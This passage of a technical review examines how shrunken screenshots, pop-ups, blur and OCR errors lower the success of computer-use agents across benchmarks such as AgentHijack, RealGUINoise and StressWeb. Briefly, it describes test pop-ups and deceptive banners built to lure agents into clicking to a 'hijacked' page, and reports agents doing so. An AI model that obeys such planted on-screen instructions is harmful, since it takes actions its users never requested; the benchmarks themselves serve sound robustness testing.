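| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.87 |

Smaller screenshots lowered all nine scores. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored highest on clean screenshots and lost the most, 12.5 points (52% of its successes). UI-TARS-72B lost 8.1 points (36%) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 4.6 points (42%). Stars lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by only 0.9 points, and subtitles by only 1.5. The stars cover at most about 4% of the screen, whereas halving the image removes detail everywhere.

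With 369 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points for a score near 24% and 1.7 points for a score near 12%. The drop for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, even without accounting for both runs using the same tasks, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for UI-TARS-72B, at 2.8 standard errors, and for Qwen, at 2.2. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V each lost 0.56 points, or about two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

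These small drops don't show that GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V are robust. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, usually because they involve a feature that doesn't exist, and an agent passes them by declaring failure. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the tasks in *OSWorld*, noticed that some agents gave up easily and so passed impossible tasks undeservedly. An agent could score 8.1% by declaring failure on every task, which requires no accurate clicks. If a model that scores 5% gets most of its successes from impossible tasks, or from tasks it can do with the keyboard, a smaller screenshot would have little effect on its score.

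All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current agents score far higher on OSWorld. The scores aren't directly comparable, because OSWorld's maintainers corrected faulty tasks in July 2025 and released a second version in June 2026. It's still doubtful that a current agent would lose half of its successes with half-size screenshots. A better agent may notice that a click missed, use a keyboard shortcut, or enlarge the page. But it may also attempt harder tasks that depend more on small controls.

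### Two explanations for the missed clicks

The obvious explanation for the drop is that the agent couldn't make out small labels and icons. It could also have been caused by a coordinate mismatch, which makes an agent miss a target it sees clearly. Jahin and Parvez had to correct for this mismatch in their grounding test.

Suppose the centre of a "Submit" button is at (1480, 360) on the 1920 × 1080 desktop. In the half-size screenshot it is at (740, 180), and a model that locates it exactly will return those coordinates. The software then has to double both numbers before it moves the mouse. Otherwise the click lands 740 pixels too far left and 180 pixels too high, possibly in another window.

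If the image is *s* times the width and height of the display, an unscaled click on a target at (*x*, *y*) misses by (1 − *s*)*x* horizontally and (1 − *s*)*y* vertically. The error is zero in the top left corner and grows towards the bottom right. At half size, an unscaled click aimed at the centre of a 96 × 32 button hits it only if that centre is within 96 pixels of the left edge of the screen and 32 pixels of the top. A model that gives positions as fractions of the image's width and height avoids the problem, because the same fractions apply to the display.

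Sun and colleagues don't say whether their software scaled the clicks. They report that UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked away from its targets in the resolution condition, but also with stars and subtitles, which don't change the image size.

The size of the drop fits either explanation. Without scaling, an agent would miss nearly every button, but it could still reach 11.69% through keyboard commands and credit for impossible tasks. Poor legibility could also account for the whole drop. When *GlassGround* shrank phone screenshots, grounding models lost about a tenth of their accuracy. An agent that loses a tenth of its accuracy on each of seven essential clicks keeps 0.9⁷, or 48%, of its successes, the same share that UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept. The close match is partly luck, since the screens and models differ, but the calculation shows that modest losses per click are enough to cause a drop this large.

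In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4V screenshots reduced to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their original width and height. They still expected answers in the coordinates of the full-size display, so the model had to convert the coordinates itself. Success rose with resolution, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the coordinate mismatch may be the reason.

They then repeated the test with numbered boxes drawn around the elements, so the agent could answer with a number instead of a position. This time, success improved when the image shrank to 768 × 432, which is smaller than AgentHijack's default, and fell noticeably only at 384 × 216.

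This evidence is suggestive but weak. With the numbered boxes, the agent also received the elements' names as text, so it didn't have to read every label from the image. Each test also used only a tenth of the tasks, or about 37. At GPT-4V's success rates on the full benchmark, that means about two solved tasks with plain screenshots and four with numbered boxes, so one lucky run could create or remove a trend.

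### Training on disturbed screens

Sun and colleagues tried to make UI-TARS-1.5-7B more robust by training it on disturbed tasks and adding a second model as an observer. The training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to success:

1. The model attempts the same task four times, each time with a randomly chosen visual disturbance.
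2. Each attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 1 for answers in the wrong format.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, (*r* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If one attempt succeeds and three fail, the advantages are about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.
4. The model's parameters shift towards the actions with positive advantages and away from the others. A limit on each update keeps the changes small.

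If all four attempts fail, they have equal rewards, so there is nothing to learn from. The algorithm then replaces one of them with a successful attempt saved earlier in training.

The observer is another copy of the trained model. Before the task begins, it checks for a locked screen or a lost connection. After each action, it compares the new screenshot with the previous one and writes a short description of what changed. The acting model receives these descriptions along with the past screenshots.

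Together, the training and the observer raised success with pop-ups from 10.28% to 21.51%. With half-size screenshots, success rose from 11.69% to 12.53%, a gain of 0.84 points or about three tasks, which is well within sampling error. Success on undisturbed tasks rose by 3.59 points, so half-size screenshots lowered the improved agent's success by 15.3 points, compared with 12.5 for the original.

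The difference probably comes from how each disturbance affects the information. AgentHijack draws pop-ups onto the screenshot with instructions to click at certain coordinates to continue, a design taken from research on deliberate attacks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked on them even when its real target was fully visible. Training can teach a model to ignore these pop-ups, and the observer can report that clicking one changed nothing.

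A model can't learn to recover detail that the image no longer contains. If the observer receives the same shrunken screenshots, it can report that a click had no effect, but it can't read an illegible label either. If the software used the wrong coordinate scale, the model could in principle learn to double its answers for small images, but the overall score shows no sign that it did.

The training method may have made this harder, because it compares attempts made under different disturbances. An attempt with half-size screenshots might fail while one with a few red stars succeeds. The algorithm then discourages the actions in the failed attempt, even if they were sensible and the attempt failed because of the low resolution. Comparing attempts under the same disturbance would avoid this.

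The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues drew the 128 training tasks from AgentHijack itself and their results table doesn't separate these tasks from the rest.

### Large displays and large images

Studies seem to disagree about whether higher screen resolution helps agents. *ScaleCUA* (2025) finds that grounding accuracy rises as screenshots go from 720p (1280 × 720) to 2K, with little further gain at 4K (3840 × 2160). In *MobileExplorer* (2026), phone agents generally succeed more often with sharper screenshots, although the paper's own method does best at the middle of three settings. But *UI-CUBE* (2025), which tests agents on business software, finds that grounding errors become more frequent as resolution increases from 1024 × 768 to 4K.

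Distinguishing the size of the display from the size of the image resolves much of the conflict. UI-CUBE changed the display. A larger display shows more of the interface around a button, which gives the agent more places to click by mistake. If the screenshot then has to shrink to fit a model's input limit, the button also covers fewer pixels in the image. AgentHijack and the 2024 OSWorld test kept the display fixed and changed only the image, so a higher resolution always meant a larger and sharper button.

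*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found no clear relationship between resolution and grounding accuracy for two 72-billion-parameter models, though accuracy was lower for small elements and crowded screens. The test set covers 83 desktop programs and more than 100 screenshot sizes, but it doesn't show the same screen at several sizes. A large screenshot of a simple media player can be easier than a small one of crowded 3D-modelling software, and such differences could hide an effect of resolution.

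*DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that grounding accuracy drops significantly as resolution rises, but the figure it cites for this is a diagram of its method. Its zooming results indirectly support the claim. The method zooms in step by step, like that of Jiang and colleagues, and searches for text and icons separately. It raised the accuracy of OS-Atlas-7B from 18.9% to 49.7% on the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, but only from 82.5% to 85.7% on the smaller screens of ScreenSpot-V2. This difference would be expected if tiny targets were the main problem on large screens, but ScreenSpot-V2 also left much less room for improvement, and its programs are simpler.

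### Sizing screenshots for current models

Many agents already work with shrunken screenshots because providers limit image size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) gives two limits for each group of models. For the Claude 4.6 family, a screenshot can have at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limits are 2,576 and 3.75 million. Anthropic shrinks any screenshot that exceeds either limit.

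The next table applies these limits to a button that is 32 pixels high on the display, with AgentHijack's default for comparison.

| Display | Model or test | Image the model processes | Height of the button in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | Claude 4.6 family | 1430 × 804 | 24 pixels |
| 3840 × 2160 | Claude 4.6 family | 1430 × 804 | 12 pixels |
| 1920 × 1080 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1920 × 1080 | 32 pixels |
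| 3840 × 2160 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2576 × 1449 | 21 pixels |
| 1920 × 1080 | AgentHijack default | 960 × 540 | 16 pixels |

A Claude 4.6 model working on a 4K display can therefore receive a smaller button than the agents in AgentHijack did, unless the operating system enlarges the interface, as it is often set to do on such displays. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, shrinks the 3456 × 2234 screen of a large MacBook Pro to about 1372 × 887. The loss is milder than it looks, because such screens normally draw a button with twice as many pixels in each direction as a standard display. Users can't change the target size, and Anthropic advises them to enlarge the text and controls in the application if Claude can't read them.

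Developers should shrink screenshots themselves, keep the proportions, and record the exact size of the image they send. They can then convert the model's answer to a position on the display:

*x*(display) = *x*(model) × display width / image width

*y*(display) = *y*(model) × display height / image height

For a 4K display and a 1280 × 720 image, the horizontal and vertical scaling factors are both 3. If the provider shrinks the image again, the model works from a different size than the software expects. Anthropic calls sending screenshots at their original resolution the most common cause of poor click accuracy. It recommends starting with 1280 × 720 for the 4.6 family and 1920 × 1080 for Opus 4.7. It advises against going below 960 × 540, which is AgentHijack's default.

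When an agent keeps missing its targets, Anthropic suggests drawing its clicks on the original screenshots. If the clicks are all off in the same direction, the scale is probably wrong. If they land just outside the target, the target is probably too small in the image. Checking AgentHijack's recorded clicks this way could show how much of the drop came from each cause. In Anthropic's tests, neither cutting screenshots into tiles nor drawing a coordinate grid over them reliably improved accuracy, and the choice of shrinking algorithm made no difference.

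A later version of the software interface removes one source of error. According to Anthropic's documentation for that version, *Computer use tool*, developers no longer declare the display size separately, and coordinates always refer to the full screenshot the model received. Developers who shrink screenshots still have to scale the click coordinates back up.

The same version lets the model zoom in on part of the screen. The software captures that region again from the display at full resolution, so the new image, unlike an enlarged crop of a blurred photograph, can contain detail that the first screenshot lost. AgentHijack's desktop also stayed at full resolution, so an agent with this kind of zoom might recover much of the detail that the half-size screenshots removed.

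## Web and phone tasks with disturbed interfaces

RealGUINoise, a benchmark by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, tests how 42 kinds of disturbance, from blurred pages to incoming calls, affect seven agents on 207 tasks.

The published shares of tasks are consistent with 172 tasks on websites and 35 in Android apps. Wu and colleagues saved working copies of pages from Google, the BBC, Amazon and other sites, and added each disturbance through the page's code. For the phone tasks, they edited the source code of five open-source apps. They tested five agents on the websites and two on the apps. Each agent attempted each task three times without the disturbance and three times with it, in at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as solved, with or without the disturbance, if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

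### Which disturbances make a page harder to read

Wu and colleagues sort the disturbances into four categories. Temporal disturbances include endless loading and an incoming call, behavioural ones include CAPTCHAs and menus that open only on hover, and logical ones include dialect and misleading labels. Most disturbances in these three categories change what the agent has to do, so they aren't observation noise. In the fourth category, visual disturbances, only some are observation noise, as the table shows.

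| Effect | On websites | On phones, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the screen harder to read | Blur with greyscale, small text, low-contrast text, unusual font, tight line spacing, tight letter spacing, heavy text shadow, inverted and darkened colours | Dark overlay, smaller text and controls |
| Blocks, distracts or changes the interface | Cookie banner, autoplaying video, embedded page, transparent layer that intercepts clicks, pop-up with a tiny close button, flashing element, automatic translation | Full-screen advertisement, rotation to landscape |

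The first row comes close to observation noise in the strict sense, but small text and tight spacing also shrink or move the links, making both reading and clicking harder.

These disturbances affect the observation channels unequally. Blurring a page with CSS degrades the screenshot but should leave the text in the HTML unchanged, so an agent that reads the HTML can still get the exact words even if the page looks illegible.

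### Small losses from poor legibility

Visual disturbances reduced the agents' success the least, by a relative 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for behavioural, 26.7% for logical and 35.3% for temporal disturbances.

The 16% average drop for visual disturbances covers a very wide range of results. Blur with greyscale had almost no effect, and the same was true of "night washout", which seems to be the dark phone overlay. Embedding one page as a window inside another, which Wu and colleagues also class as visual, caused a relative drop of up to 100%. Poor legibility alone therefore probably caused a drop of less than 16%, although the category average doesn't show how much less.

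These results don't establish that blur is harmless. With 172 web tasks and 39 kinds of web disturbance, each kind gets four or five tasks on average, so a few lucky runs could hide a moderate drop in performance. Three of the five web agents also receive text from the page, which blur doesn't affect. The strength of the blur, which mattered in the household-appliance test, is also unknown. A heavier loss of detail can greatly reduce performance. For example, AgentHijack's best agent succeeded about half as often with half-size screenshots.

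*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, also found modest losses from visual damage, with a more reliable scoring method. It tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the benchmark, under six disturbances. Each model received screenshots and the page's HTML and could take up to 100 steps. Scripts checked whether the model had passed checkpoints, such as filling in a form correctly. The table gives the average share of checkpoints passed.

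| Condition | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | about 54% |
| Cluttered page source, with split-up text and hidden or decoy elements | 49.8% |
| Text resized, elements rotated and shifted | 45.8% |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Single clicks replaced by double clicks, with a notice | 31.3% |
| Single clicks replaced by double clicks, without a notice | 26.2% |

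Bai and colleagues conclude that agents are relatively robust to perceptual noise, moderately affected by unreliable actions and very vulnerable to changed rules. Their results support the claim about changed rules better than the claim about perceptual noise. Rotating and shifting elements lowered performance about as much as making a third of all actions fail. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55.0% to 41.6% with the distorted layout, slightly below its 42.3% with pop-ups.

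Both rankings also depend on how strong the researchers made each disturbance. There is no common scale for blur and loading delays, so a heavier blur or a shorter delay could reverse the order. The results still show that an agent can perform worse when an interface behaves unexpectedly than when it is somewhat hard to read.

### Comparing agents by what they observe

The seven agents in RealGUINoise receive very different observations. The next table shows their relative drops in performance under visual disturbances, including those that block or mislead.

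| Agent | What it observes | How it selects a target | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text returned by its tools, no screenshot | Through a tool | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | By coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | By coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, OCR and detected icons | By coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with marked elements, and their text | From a list of elements | 20.0% |
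| Browser-Use | Screenshot and DOM | From a list of elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot and a text list of elements | From a list of elements | 62.5% |

The two smallest drops in success were for an agent that gets no picture of the page and an agent that gets only the picture. Browser-Use gets both the picture and the page structure, yet it lost six times as large a share of its successes as either of them, so a second input channel evidently doesn't guarantee robustness.

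Wu and colleagues suggest that page structure helps an agent only while it matches what is on the screen and what the agent's actions will do. For instance, a cookie banner may cover a button that the DOM still lists as usual. Agents that click on coordinates might avoid some of these mismatches, and each of the three that do so lost less performance than any of the three that choose from a list. But if the method of selection made no difference, two groups of three would still separate this completely by chance one time in ten.

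Wu and colleagues call these associations exploratory because the agents differ in their platform, in how they select targets and carry out actions, and in how they organise their work, as well as in their observations. Mobile-Agent-E, for example, has separate stages for planning and for reflecting on what it has done. Any of these differences could explain why one agent recovered from a disturbance and another didn't. Other experiments test a channel's value much better by adding or removing it in an otherwise fixed agent.

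The phone agents seem easier to compare, because both ran on the same platform and solved 40.0% of the undisturbed tasks. Across all disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7% and AppAgent to 8.6%. With 35 tasks, those percentages correspond to a drop from 14 solved tasks to 9 for Mobile-Agent-E and 3 for AppAgent.

The counts are even smaller for visual disturbances alone. Successes fell by 12.5% for Mobile-Agent-E and 62.5% for AppAgent. With at most 14 successes to start from, those percentages are possible only if each agent solved eight of these tasks without the disturbance, so Mobile-Agent-E lost one and AppAgent lost five. If the two agents were equally fragile, a gap at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time.

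There is more data on the web agents, but their scores without disturbances differ widely, with 85.6% for Self-Operating Computer and 31.3% for WebVoyager. OpenManus had the smallest relative drop over all four categories, at 13.8%. Stronger agents probably also count for more in the category results. The plain average of the seven visual drops is 22.8%, well above the 16.0% that Wu and colleagues report. Pooling all tasks could explain the difference, because it would give more weight to agents that solved more of them.

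### Measuring changes in an agent's path

An agent can solve a disturbed task by a much longer route. To capture this, Wu and colleagues define the Action Difference Rate (ADR), which compares the agent's steps in a disturbed run with its steps in a clean one. Each step consists of the relevant state before the action, the action, and the state afterwards. GPT-5.5, a language model, lines up the two runs and counts the edits needed to turn the clean run into the disturbed one:

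ADR = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of steps replaced by different ones, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of steps in the clean run.

Suppose an agent has to report a museum's opening hours. In the clean run it clicks the search box, types the museum's name, opens the right result and reports the hours, so *N* is 4. On a page with tiny text, it opens the wrong result, goes back, then continues as before. The two added steps give an ADR of 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent gives up after typing the name, two steps are missing and the ADR is again 0.5, although this run failed.

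A low ADR is therefore not a sign of robustness. AppAgent had the lowest average ADR, 0.79, and solved the fewest disturbed tasks, perhaps because it often stopped early. Self-Operating Computer had the highest ADR, 1.34, and solved the most. Its edits outnumbered the steps in its clean runs, which is consistent with an agent that keeps trying after an action goes wrong.

Visual disturbances had the highest ADR of the four categories, at 1.15, even though they reduced success the least. The ADR was 1.06 for temporal disturbances, 0.96 for logical ones and 0.80 for behavioural ones. However, visual disturbances had the highest ADR for only two of the seven agents. When every agent counts equally, their average ADR is 1.09, barely above the 1.05 for logical disturbances.

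The high visual score probably comes mostly from disturbances that block the page, because dismissing them takes extra steps. In the museum task, even an agent that closes a pop-up at once and makes no mistakes has an ADR of 0.25. Results for individual disturbances fit this explanation. Among pairs in which both the clean and the disturbed run succeeded, the ADR was 1.60 for the pop-up with a tiny close button and 0.24 for heavy text shadow, which only makes the page harder to read.

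Across all disturbances, successful pairs still had a mean ADR of 0.81, which Wu and colleagues treat as substantial instability that success rates don't show. They validated the measure by deleting, inserting and replacing steps in recorded runs and checking that it counted the edits correctly. But they don't report the ADR between two clean runs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81 comes from the disturbances.

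Agents vary from run to run even when the interface is not disturbed. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 desktop tasks. All five runs succeeded on a spreadsheet task to tidy film titles, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. The longest run entered formulas row by row, while the shortest filled the whole column at once.

If each batch counts as a step, comparing the longest and shortest of these runs gives an ADR of at least 5/7 (0.71) with the longer run as the reference, and at least 5/2 (2.5) with the shorter. This task was unusual, since the number of batches typically varied by only one over the five runs. Still, it shows that two successful runs can differ greatly without any noise, and that the score depends heavily on which run is the reference.

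In RealGUINoise, successful runs with shadowed text had an ADR of only 0.24, so ordinary variation on those tasks was probably no larger. The disturbances may therefore explain most of the 0.81, although the shadow result comes from a handful of tasks. Wu and colleagues could measure ordinary variation without running the agents again, because they already have three clean runs of every task and can recompute their measures from stored recordings.

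### Unsafe actions

Every agent's safety score, the share of attempts with no unsafe action or consequence, fell when the interface was disturbed. Claude Computer Use had the largest fall among the web agents, from 98.6% to 78.6%, while the smallest relative fall was 3.2%. Both phone agents scored 100% without disturbances, but with them Mobile-Agent-E fell to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3%.

Part of this fall results from the test's design. Some disturbances, such as deceptive banners, lead to a page announcing that the agent has been hijacked, and reaching that page counts as unsafe. The clean version has no such banners, so an agent can't make that mistake there. An illegible label could also lead an agent to press the wrong button, but these scores combine all four categories and don't show how often that happened. The score also treats all violations alike, so a click on a misleading advertisement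 counts as much as an unwanted purchase.

### Three attempts, ten steps and a language model as judge

RealGUINoise scores each task by the best of three attempts, so it records no loss when an agent solves a task in all three clean attempts but in only one of the three with blur. Many agents have mixed results even on unchanged tasks. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of desktop tasks scored zero in at least one of three identical runs and above zero in at least one other. Some of the variation comes from clocks, notifications and loading times, which differ from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) also points to ambiguous instructions and to differences in how an agent approaches the same task.

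Scores can vary widely between runs of the same task. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Taking the best of three runs would make both models look fairly capable.

The strongest agents may be more consistent from run to run. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its average success rate was 87.2% with one attempt and 88.0% with the best of five. Best-of-three scoring would hide little inconsistency in such an agent on clean tasks. Noise could make the agent less consistent, however, and reporting all three disturbed runs separately would show this.

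The ten-step limit can make the loss look larger. In one shopping task, an agent clicked a deceptive banner, landed on the hijacked page and spent several steps searching the page's source code. It then returned to the original page and searched for "white dress", as it should have done at the start, but ran out of steps before it could report a result. With a higher limit, the run might have counted as a success.

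Wu and colleagues set the limit at ten steps after people had completed all the trial tasks within it. The number of steps people take is a poor guide to how many an agent needs. In StressWeb, people took 7 steps per task on average without disturbances, while the eight models took between 49 and 80. The limit in RealGUINoise also allows some agents more actions than others, because one step of an agent's internal loop can contain several actions.

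GPT-5.5 compares the recorded actions and screenshots with a reference solution to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In a trial, it agreed with human reviewers on success in 94.44% of cases and on safety in 97.22%. Both percentages would fit a sample of 36 cases, with two disagreements on success and one on safety. If the sample was that small, the true rate of agreement on success could be as low as about 81%.

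The judge's occasional errors could distort the comparison between clean and disturbed runs if they are more common in one than the other. The judge works from the recorded screenshots, so on a blurred page it has to interpret the same blurred image as the agent. The trial included both kinds of run, but the reported agreement rates combine them. StressWeb avoids this problem by using scripts that check the state of the page.

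The judge also follows a lenient rule, counting an attempt as successful if the agent performed the correct action at any point, even if it later became confused. This prevents an agent from failing because a saved copy of a shop's website can't process an order. But it also counts as a success when an agent presses the right button, fails to recognise the result and keeps clicking. Blur could cause that behaviour, and the success rate wouldn't show it.

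The phone results cover too few tasks to support conclusions about individual disturbances. The 35 tasks seem to pair each of the five apps with each of seven disturbances, which leaves five tasks per disturbance. *D-GARA* has 152 phone tasks in eight widely used apps, but it tests interruptions, such as network faults and permission requests, rather than screens that are hard to read.

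## Text read from images and OCR errors

An agent can get text from an image, such as a scan or a photograph, in two ways. A separate OCR program can transcribe the text for the agent's language model. If that model is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, it can also read the image directly.

### Garbled letters and fluent rewriting

Traditional OCR programs and vision-language models tend to fail differently. A traditional OCR program recognises shapes and makes little use of which words are likely, so a damaged "Total amount" may come out as "Tota1 arnount". A vision-language model combines the image with what it has learned about language, which helps it fill in a smudged letter but may also lead it to output a likely word in place of the printed one. An agent can often recognise garbled letters as a mistake, but a fluent substitute looks like correct text.

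*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open vision-language models with traditional OCR on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. On real scans, only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text, added formatting codes or switched to the wrong script.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested directly whether models rewrite text when asked to transcribe it. They took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered each text as a clean page. In one English version they scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". In others they replaced letters with random or similar-looking ones. A correct transcript keeps the misspellings. Every letter was legible, so any error came from the system's reading rather than from the image.

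On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional OCR programs and by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose vision-language models. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate rose by at most 0.23 points, which shows that a vision-language model can transcribe faithfully.

Many of the new errors were in words that Lee and colleagues hadn't changed. For five of the 15 systems, the table gives the percentage of words each got wrong.

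| System | Unaltered page | Untouched words on a page with scrambled words | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35 | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 2.45 | 3.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40 | 2.93 | 3.95 |

Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on untouched words rose 7.3-fold when other words on the page were scrambled. On an average page of about 600 words, that means roughly 16 errors in untouched words instead of two. The scrambled words add about two errors. Skipped words count as errors, so a single dropped line can add many. Scores on clean pages did not predict this, since Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3 Flash were equally accurate there.

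When olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents, misread a scrambled word, 59% of the time it wrote the original spelling instead of the scrambled one. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 24% of its mistakes, and Tesseract in none. Lee and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but the four kinds of error in their table add up to 100%, which leaves no room for correct readings. olmOCR misread only 4.8% of the scrambled words, so it restored the original spelling of just under 3% of them.

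In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word per page. It restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but never a random string. Some of its layers gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the original, so it didn't simply overlook the scrambling. It restored words mostly when its internal representation of the altered version stayed close to that of the original. It restored up to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more.

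When Qwen3-VL-4B was told to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing, the extra errors caused by scrambling fell by about half, from 2.04 to 1.07 points. But the instruction also raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, so an agent that mostly reads clean text could do worse with it.

Lee and colleagues also tested systems on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes, which can't be guessed from knowledge of language. Systems that first transcribed the page and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median score of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for models that read the codes directly from the image. But the models that read directly from the image were all small open models, so part of the gap may come from Sonnet being better at picking out the right codes.

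A separate OCR program doesn't always read text more accurately than an agent's own vision model. *Coati* (2026), which describes an agent for phones, reports that a small OCR model matched 77% of 96 test phrases, the agent's vision model matched 91%, and a stronger OCR program matched all of them. An earlier version of the agent replaced the vision model's text with OCR output, which changed a correct "1.3M subscribers" to "3M sul". The current version never overwrites the vision model's text with OCR output.

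### What the character error rate leaves out

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). It counts the edits that separate the OCR output from the correct text:

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of substituted characters, *D* the number missing, *I* the number of extra ones, and *N* the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate applies the same formula to words.

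Suppose two OCR programs read an invoice of 400 characters. The first makes one mistake, reading the total of 1,500 as 7,500, so its character error rate (CER) is 0.25%. The second gets ten letters wrong in the footer, "Thank you for your business", so its CER is 2.5%. An agent that pays the invoice overpays by 6,000 with the first program and pays the right amount with the second, even though the second program's CER is ten times as high.

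An average error rate can also understate how well a model reads the parts of a screen that an agent needs. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), a model that converted phone screens into text missed 22.1% of all elements, but only 6.4% of those an agent had clicked or typed into when it solved tasks with exact text.

Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, found a case in which the OCR system with the lower character error rate (CER) led to fewer correct answers. They blurred 4,013 images of signs, packaging and documents at σ = 5 and asked 7,000 questions about the text. Two OCR systems passed their output to the same small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The model got 42.8% of the answers exactly right using the first system, which had a CER of 0.42, and 57.5% using the second, which had a CER of 0.46. Vatsi and colleagues suggest that losing a key name or number does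 more harm than several wrong letters elsewhere.

However, their published scores are inconsistent. They also report the average similarity between the given and correct answers, where an exact match scores 1. This average can't be lower than the share of exact answers, but the second system has an average of 0.54 and 57.5% exact answers. Perhaps the two measures treat capitals or punctuation differently. The first system's average similarity is 0.59, which reverses the ranking, so the result is weaker support than it first appears.

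The study also compared OCR with direct reading. Qwen2-VL-2B answered 38.0% of the questions correctly from the blurred image alone, fewer than with either OCR system. But both OCR systems had been trained on blurred text. When they lacked that training, the model answered 32.5% and 28.0% of the questions correctly, fewer than from the image alone.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) provides better evidence that a lower CER does not always mean more useful text. Five open language models extracted fields such as the date and the total from the OCR text of 494 forms and receipts. The OCR program EasyOCR had a lower CER than Tesseract on the forms (0.50 against 0.55) and on one of two sets of receipts (0.41 against 0.43). In both cases, four of the five models still got more fields exactly right from Tesseract's text. Reading order may be part of the reason. An OCR program that reads a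 form column by column can recognise every character and still have a high CER if the reference text goes row by row.

### Answering questions from damaged text

*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on roughly 60,000 questions about historical newspapers, books and other documents, once with corrected text and once with the raw OCR output. With raw text, the share of responses that contained the right answer fell by a relative 8% to 15% in English, depending on the model, and by 19% to 22% in French, even though the French texts had a lower average character error rate (5.2% against 9.9%). The French and English documents also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

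Piryani and colleagues then sorted the texts by how many substitutions, insertions and deletions they contained. In English and French, answers worsened fastest as substitutions increased, while insertions did moderate harm until they became frequent. This doesn't show that one substitution does more harm than one insertion. The median English text had 61 substitutions but only 30 insertions and seven deletions, so a text with "many substitutions" contained more errors. The labels for insertions and deletions may also be swapped, because the paper counts an insertion as a character that must be added to repair the text but later describes insertions as superfluous characters.

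In German, the share of responses with the right answer fell by about 60% or more. But human judges rated the German reference answers only 1.59 out of 5 for correctness, so the drop is weak evidence about OCR.

Correcting the text with a language model before answering had mixed results on 513 English questions. It raised the share of exact answers from 9.4% to 12.3% but lowered the share of responses that contained the right answer from 46.2% to 43.1%. With text corrected by people, 16.8% of answers were exact. The correcting model may have repaired common words but replaced some rare names with more likely ones.

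In Anvari's tests, OCR errors damaged the values of fields more than their names. On one set of receipts, Qwen2.5-7B found over 99% of the fields in both clean text and PaddleOCR's output, but the share with exactly the right value fell from 68.7% with clean text to 57.4% with PaddleOCR's output. On one receipt, PaddleOCR turned the date 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", which is visibly wrong, and the model turned that into 7/02/2018, which looks normal. An agent that uses a separate OCR program can therefore still get a plausible but false reading.

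Compared with clean text, OCR noise also changed which model did best in 10 of Anvari's 27 comparisons, which covered three sets of documents, three OCR programs and three measures. Seven of the ten changes come from only 47 forms, where Mistral-7B overtook Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes by less than half a percentage point. By the exact-value measure alone, the best model changed in two of nine comparisons. These results are a reason to test models on OCR text before choosing one for scanned documents, but they don't show that clean-text rankings are generally useless.

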